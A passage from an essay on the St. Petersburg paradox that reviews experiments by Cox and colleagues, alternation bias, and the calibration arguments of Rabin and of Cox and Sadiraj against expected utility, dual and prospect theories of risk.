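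The one-toss loss game gives stronger evidence by itself. A player receives 1 euro and then pays either 2 euros or nothing, so the game is an even chance of winning or losing 1 euro. Anyone who is risk averse or loss averse should refuse it, yet 9 of the 15 students accepted. The students may not be typical, since people who volunteer for an experiment where they can lose money are probably less afraid of losses than most.

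The second experiment, with 86 students, used waiting time as the stake. Fifty of them had to wait in a cabin without a phone or a book, 25 for 10 minutes and 25 for 45. They could accept or refuse each of nine games. A game with at most N tosses first cut the wait by N minutes, then added 2ⁿ minutes if the first head came on toss n. The average wait was the same whether they played or not. In both groups, refusals rose with the maximum number of tosses, and nobody in the 10-minute group accepted all nine games.

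The other 36 students made ten choices between a fairly safe wait of 30 or 40 minutes and a risky one of 5 or 60. The probability of the shorter wait rose from row to row, and a risk-neutral person would switch to the risky option in row 5. Cox and colleagues classed the 27 students who switched earlier as risk-seeking. They conclude that explaining the refusals in the waiting games by risk aversion would contradict the attitudes measured in this test. Hayden and Platt had already cited the 2009 version as evidence that something other than a concave utility function determines how people value the St. Petersburg game.

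That conclusion is too strong for the data. Of the 27 risk-seeking students, 19 switched in row 4, just one row before a risk-neutral person would. The risky option in that row had an average wait of 38 minutes instead of 36, so these students accepted two extra minutes on average for a 40% chance of leaving after five. Only eight students showed a stronger taste for risk, and none of the 36 students tested played the St. Petersburg games. The test also included no wait longer than an hour, while the nine-toss game could add more than eight hours. People may well gamble on a wait of 5 or 60 minutes and still refuse to risk waiting a whole working day.

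### A coin or an urn

People may also refuse because they misjudge the odds. Many expect heads to become more likely after tails, which psychologists call alternation bias. Long runs of tails, and the large prizes that depend on them, then seem less likely than they are.

Kaivanto and Kroll (2014), in *Alternation Bias and Reduction in St. Petersburg Gambles*, tested this with real money. They offered a six-toss game with an expected value of 8 euros in two forms, one with coin tosses and one with a single draw from an urn of 64 numbered balls. Both had the same prizes and probabilities, which participants saw in a table. The median certainty equivalent was 6 euros for the coin and 8 euros for the urn.

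A utility function for money cannot explain this difference, since both forms offer the same amounts with the same probabilities. The 8 euros for the urn may reflect risk neutrality when there is no coin, or a tendency to choose near the middle of the list of sure amounts, which ran from 1 to 15 euros. The difference between the two forms is more reliable, because both used the same list.

In earlier experiments, the perceived probability of heads after tails was about 0.6. A person who held this belief and maximised expected value would value bet 4 at €3.93 and buy it for €3.75, but would value bet 5 at €4.54 and refuse to pay €4.75. Applying this rule to everyone in Magdeburg correctly predicts 197 of the 270 choices, almost as many as the best rules do, without assuming any risk aversion.

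Alternation bias does not explain everything Kaivanto and Kroll observed. In a second experiment with 40 students, 10% gave up 2 euros to play a two-toss game with the urn instead of the coin, which is more than any belief about the second toss could justify. Some people apparently dislike a sequence of tosses for other reasons, such as its complexity or the wait for the result. The Magdeburg refusals may therefore partly reflect how people think about coin tosses, not only how much risk they will accept.

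## What do the refusals imply for theories of risk?

On their own, the Magdeburg refusals count only against expected value theory, since any theory that allows for risk aversion can accommodate them. Cox and colleagues claim no more than that in their short paper. In their 2008 essay, however, Cox and Sadiraj use the experiment in a wider case against all the leading theories of choice under risk. They argue that if prizes can grow without limit, each theory leads either to its own St. Petersburg paradox or to an equally strange aversion to risk.

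### If utility has no upper limit

Bernoulli's logarithm gives the original game a modest value because utility grows more slowly than the prizes do. A host can undo this by making the prizes grow faster. Suppose that a first head on toss n pays e to the power 2ⁿ dollars, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of that prize is 2ⁿ, so a player with logarithmic utility and no other wealth has an expected utility of

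(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This player prefers the game to any sure sum. The first four prizes are $7.39, $54.60, $2,981 and about $8.9 million.

The same method works for every utility function without an upper limit. The host chooses a prize for toss n with a utility of at least 2ⁿ, so each toss adds at least one unit of expected utility. Economists had known this about expected utility theory for decades, and many responded by assuming that utility has an upper limit.

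### If utility has an upper limit

Suppose a person's utility can approach some limit but never exceed it. An even chance of x dollars or a huge prize then has an expected utility no higher than halfway between the utility of x and the limit. Some finite sum has a utility above that halfway point, so the person prefers that sum for certain to an even chance of x or any other prize, however large.

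Cox and Sadiraj illustrate this with exponential utility, 1 − e^(−λy), which approaches 1 as the amount y grows. A larger λ means greater risk aversion. With this function, an even chance of $x or a larger prize is never worth more than x + (ln 2)/λ dollars, however large the prize. If λ is 0.29, (ln 2)/λ is $2.39, so the person takes a sure $25 over an even chance of $22 or any fortune. If λ is 0.07, the person takes a sure $32 over the same gamble.

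These examples are absurd, but the general result only guarantees that some finite sum exists. If λ is one billionth, the sum is x plus $693 million, and it is not strange to prefer that to a coin toss for a larger fortune. A limit on utility is a problem only if utility levels off at amounts that people still care about. The utility functions that economists fit to small laboratory gambles often level off at such amounts.

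### Theories that transform probabilities

Unlike expected utility theory, the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987) takes money at face value but transforms the probability of winning at least a given amount. Rank-dependent utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, transform both money and probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory also measures gains and losses from a reference point and treats the two differently.

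All of these theories value a gamble by multiplying the value of each prize by a decision weight and adding the results. If every weight is positive and the value of money has no upper limit, a host who knows the weights can choose prizes large enough to make every toss contribute at least one unit of value, so the paradox returns.

The dual theory gives a simple example. Suppose that a person squares the probability of winning at least a given amount. In the unlimited game, the weight on the prize for toss n is the squared probability of winning at least that prize minus the squared probability of winning more:

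(1/2ⁿ⁻¹)² − (1/2ⁿ)² = 3/4ⁿ

The original game is then worth 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3 dollars, but if the prizes are 4ⁿ dollars instead of 2ⁿ, every toss adds 3 dollars and the value is infinite again. The problem of limited utility can't arise in the dual theory, because money at face value has no upper limit. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory can have either problem, depending on their function for money.

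Blavatskyy points out in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* that cumulative prospect theory can fail even in the original game. Researchers usually assume that a gain of x has the value x^α and a small probability p has a weight close to p^γ. The contribution of toss n is then roughly proportional to 2^((α − γ)n), so the sum is finite only if α is smaller than γ. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates were 0.88 and 0.61, so each toss adds about 20% more than the one before. Six of the eight sets of published estimates that Blavatskyy lists imply that people would pay any price for the game.

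Rieger and Wang, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory and the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2006), found that a gamble with a finite expected value can have infinite value under cumulative prospect theory. For example, if a game that ends on toss n pays 1.75ⁿ dollars, its expected value is 7 dollars. But with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates, each toss adds about 7% more value than the last, so the total is infinite. Expected utility theory avoids this as long as utility is concave.

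The heavy weights on small probabilities also matter in short games. Applied to the Magdeburg bets, Tversky and Kahneman's full set of estimates, which includes a loss weight of 2.25, predicts that people will refuse bets 1 to 5, narrowly accept bet 6 and accept bets 7 to 9. The majority did the opposite on every bet, and the estimates correctly predict only 71 of the 270 choices. Other parameter values would do better, so the result counts against Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, not every version of the theory.

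### Affordable games as tests of fitted theories

An experimenter can truncate a generalised St. Petersburg game, as the Magdeburg group truncated the original. Cox and Sadiraj propose using such games to check the utility functions that economists estimate from other choices. The Magdeburg bets test expected value theory in the same way.

For a person whose utility is the square root of the prize, suitable prizes are 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 dollars. The game pays the first four for a first head on tosses one to four, and 256 dollars if all four tosses land tails. Its expected value is

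(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 16) + (1/16 × 64) + (1/16 × 256) = 23.50 dollars

and its expected utility is

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + (1/16 × 8) + (1/16 × 16) = 3

The game has a utility of 3, the same as 9 dollars, so its certainty equivalent is 9 dollars. The theory predicts that a person with square-root utility prefers a sure 10 dollars to the game, whereas a risk-neutral person would choose the game even over a sure 23 dollars. The square root is a fair choice for this test because it lies near the middle of the estimates that Cox and Sadiraj cite from earlier experiments.

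A person with square-root utility seems far too eager to play the unlimited game, but may be too cautious when the number of tosses is limited to what the host can afford. Logarithmic utility implies even more caution. If the host stops the game with exponential prizes after two tails and then pays $2,981, the expected value is about $763. A player with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would still sell the game for $54.60, despite a 1 in 4 chance of the $2,981 prize.

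Simple two-prize gambles can serve the same purpose. One utility function fitted to laboratory data implies that people prefer $4.30 for sure to an even chance of $77 or nothing, which would be easy to test. For cumulative prospect theory, Cox and Sadiraj suggest a game with prizes of $4, $36, $96, $220 and $503, but they give inconsistent predictions. They write that a person with the assumed parameters prefers a sure $26 to the game, but the certainty equivalent in their table is $46.88. The standard formula gives $46.88, so a test that offered $26 would check the wrong prediction.

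### Rabin's calibration argument

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that expected utility theory can have trouble with ordinary gambles too. Suppose that someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If utility depends on total wealth w, the refusal means that

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

On average, each of the 110 dollars they might gain is worth at most 10/11 as much to them as each of the 100 dollars they might lose. If utility is concave, an extra dollar at wealth w + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as an extra dollar at w − 100, which is $210 lower.

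If the same person would also refuse the gamble when they are $210 richer, the value of a dollar falls by the same factor again. After 115 such steps, which cover about $24,000, an extra dollar is worth less than 0.00002 of its starting value, so large prizes add almost nothing. In Rabin's example, a person refuses the gamble at every wealth level up to $300,000. The theory implies that, with $290,000, this person would also refuse an even chance of losing $6,000 or gaining $180 million.

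The argument depends on the same person refusing a gamble at many levels of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj object that nobody had observed this, although many economists, and a Nobel committee, had accepted the conclusion. In the experiments others cited as support, each person decided on a given gamble only once. Even if a thousand people with different fortunes all refuse, each may have a utility function that bends sharply only near their own wealth.

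This objection is logically correct, but it requires each person's utility function to bend at the wealth they happen to have, and nothing in the theory explains why it should. Cox and Sadiraj suggest testing this directly by giving one person various sums in advance and offering the same gamble after each.

### What logarithmic utility over wealth implies for bet 9

A similar calculation shows that concave utility of total wealth can't easily explain the Magdeburg refusals. A person with logarithmic utility accepts bet 9 if the average of ln(w − 8.75 + prize) is at least ln w, where w is their wealth before paying. The two are equal when w is about €1,664, so anyone richer should accept bet 9 and all the shorter bets. The threshold is about €155 for bet 6, €62 for bet 5 and €1.88 for bet 1.

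Cox and colleagues do not report the wealth of the people who refused bet 9. A student may well have less than €1,664 in the bank, but total wealth also includes belongings and, in many versions of the theory, future earnings, so most participants probably had more. A person with €100,000 would refuse bet 9 only if their relative risk aversion were above about 57, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility.

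Logarithmic utility fits people's choices much better if they consider only a small budget. With this utility, someone who thinks they have €100 to spend accepts bets 1 to 5 and refuses the rest, exactly as the majority did.

The nine choices can't support Rabin's argument, which requires a person to refuse the same gamble at different levels of wealth. Each participant faced nine different gambles at a single level. Refusing bet 9 limits how utility can change between a loss of €8.75 and a gain of €503.25, but it doesn't show what the person would do if they were richer, so the 10/11 steps have no basis.

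### Experiments designed for the calibration argument

Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt therefore ran separate experiments with Utteeyo Dasgupta. The final report is *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues 2013). In the first experiment, held in Calcutta in 2004, 30 students made six choices, each between a sure sum and an even chance of getting 30 rupees more or 20 rupees less. The sure sums ranged from 100 to 6,000 rupees, and a random draw decided which choice counted. The 50-rupee difference between the gamble's two outcomes was about a day's income for the students, and 6,000 rupees was four or five months' income.

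A person who always takes the sure sum follows Rabin's pattern, with income in place of wealth. If they would make the same choice at every sum in between, expected utility theory implies that they prefer a certain 1,000 rupees to a coin flip between 100 rupees and more than 10²² rupees.

The second kind of experiment tested the dual theory by varying the probabilities. In Magdeburg, 31 people made nine choices between two options. In row j, option A paid €40 with probability j/10. Option B paid €40 with probability (j − 1)/10 and €10 with probability 2/10, so its expected value was €2 lower. Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the same option in every row, and always choosing B is ordinary risk aversion.

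For the dual theory, however, always choosing B is a serious problem. If f(p) is the transformed probability, a preference for B in row j implies

f((j + 1)/10) − f(j/10) ≥ 3 × [f(j/10) − f((j − 1)/10)]

Each tenth of probability must therefore have at least three times the weight of the one before. If the first weight is 1, the smallest possible weights are 1, 3, 9 and so on up to 19,683. The first five add up to 121 and all ten to 29,524, so an even chance gets at most 1/244 of the total weight. A person who always chooses B should then take €1,000 for certain over an even chance of €244,000. The St. Petersburg bets don't have this pattern either, because their prices and top prizes change with the probabilities.

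Cox and colleagues again used a mixture model to estimate how many people follow the problematic patterns. These are the estimates for the strictest pattern, in which a person wants the safer option every time:

| Experiment | What varied | People | Estimated share | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcutta, +30 or −20 rupees | Sure sum | 30 | 43% | 25–62% |
| Calcutta, +90 or −50 rupees | Sure sum | 40 | 82% | 70–94% |
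| Magdeburg, +110 or −100 euros | Sure sum | 41 | 54% | 39–68% |
| Magdeburg, prizes of 40 and 10 euros | Probabilities | 31 | 65% | 49–81% |
| Calcutta, prizes of 400 and 80 rupees | Probabilities | 40 | 72% | 58–86% |
| Atlanta, prizes of 14 and 4 dollars | Probabilities | 39 | 74% | 55–93% |
| Atlanta, prizes of 40 and 10 dollars | Probabilities | 22 | 56% | 37–75% |

Two more groups in Atlanta, who received a ninth of the payoff from every decision instead of the full payoff from one, had estimated shares of 81% and 76%.

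The Magdeburg experiment with sure sums is the least convincing of these. The sums went up to €110,000, but participants received real money only if an experimenter won two roulette bets in a row on their behalf. The chance of that was 1 in 1,444, so the choices were close to hypothetical.

The shares also depend on the model. *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2008), an earlier draft, put the share in the Magdeburg probability experiment at 86%, with an interval from 73% to 99%. The final article puts it at 65% to 71%, depending on which patterns are counted. For the first Calcutta experiment, the draft gave 40% or 50%, and the final article gives 43% to 48%. With no allowance for error, the draft found that the answers of 8 of 30 people in Calcutta and 13 of 30 in Magdeburg matched a problematic pattern. Even these lower counts are too high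 to dismiss the patterns as rare.

A larger gap between the data and the theorem is that the calculation for Calcutta assumes a person refuses the gamble at every whole number of rupees from 100 to 6,000, while the participants answered for only six sums, up to 2,000 rupees apart. Someone who refuses at 2,000 and 4,000 would presumably also refuse at 3,000, but participants were not asked about that sum.

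### Replies to the calibration argument

One way to defend expected utility theory is to apply utility to the income from a gamble instead of total wealth. Rabin's example then no longer works, because refusing a gamble at one level of wealth implies nothing about utility at another. Cox and Sadiraj (2006) conclude that calibration either has no general implication for expected utility theory or is a problem for every theory with a concave function for positive amounts of money. The Calcutta experiment, designed for the second case, varied the income itself, so its results also apply to the income version of expected utility theory, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory with a fixed reference point of zero.

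Prospect theory can avoid this problem if the reference point moves. A person who treats each sure sum as the starting point sees the same gamble in all six rows, a gain of 30 rupees or a loss of 20, so the value of money does not have to fall over any range of incomes. But this person should make the same choice in every row, and in the draft Cox and colleagues report that 77% of the Calcutta participants did not. Some may have made mistakes, but a statistical test that allows for errors still rejected constant choices at the 5% level, which is moderate evidence from 30 people.

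Moving the reference point does not help in the experiments with varying probabilities, where the prizes stay the same from row to row. Cox and colleagues conclude that a theory can survive both kinds of calibration if it does not transform probabilities and lets the reference point vary. They find these features in a version of Harry Markowitz's 1952 model, but leave open whether it would pass other tests.

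Economists can also reply that real choices involve limited sums. Without unlimited prizes, a theory may imply neither a St. Petersburg paradox nor an absurd fear of risk, and Cox and Sadiraj accept that whether it does is then an empirical question. The implications depend heavily on the range of incomes over which people refuse small gambles. If a person refuses to risk losing 100 to gain 110 at every income from 100 to 6,000, expected utility theory implies only that they prefer 3,000 for certain to an even chance of 6,690 or 100, which is sensible. If they refuse at every income up to 50,000, they must also prefer the 3,000 to an even chance of 400 billion or 100.
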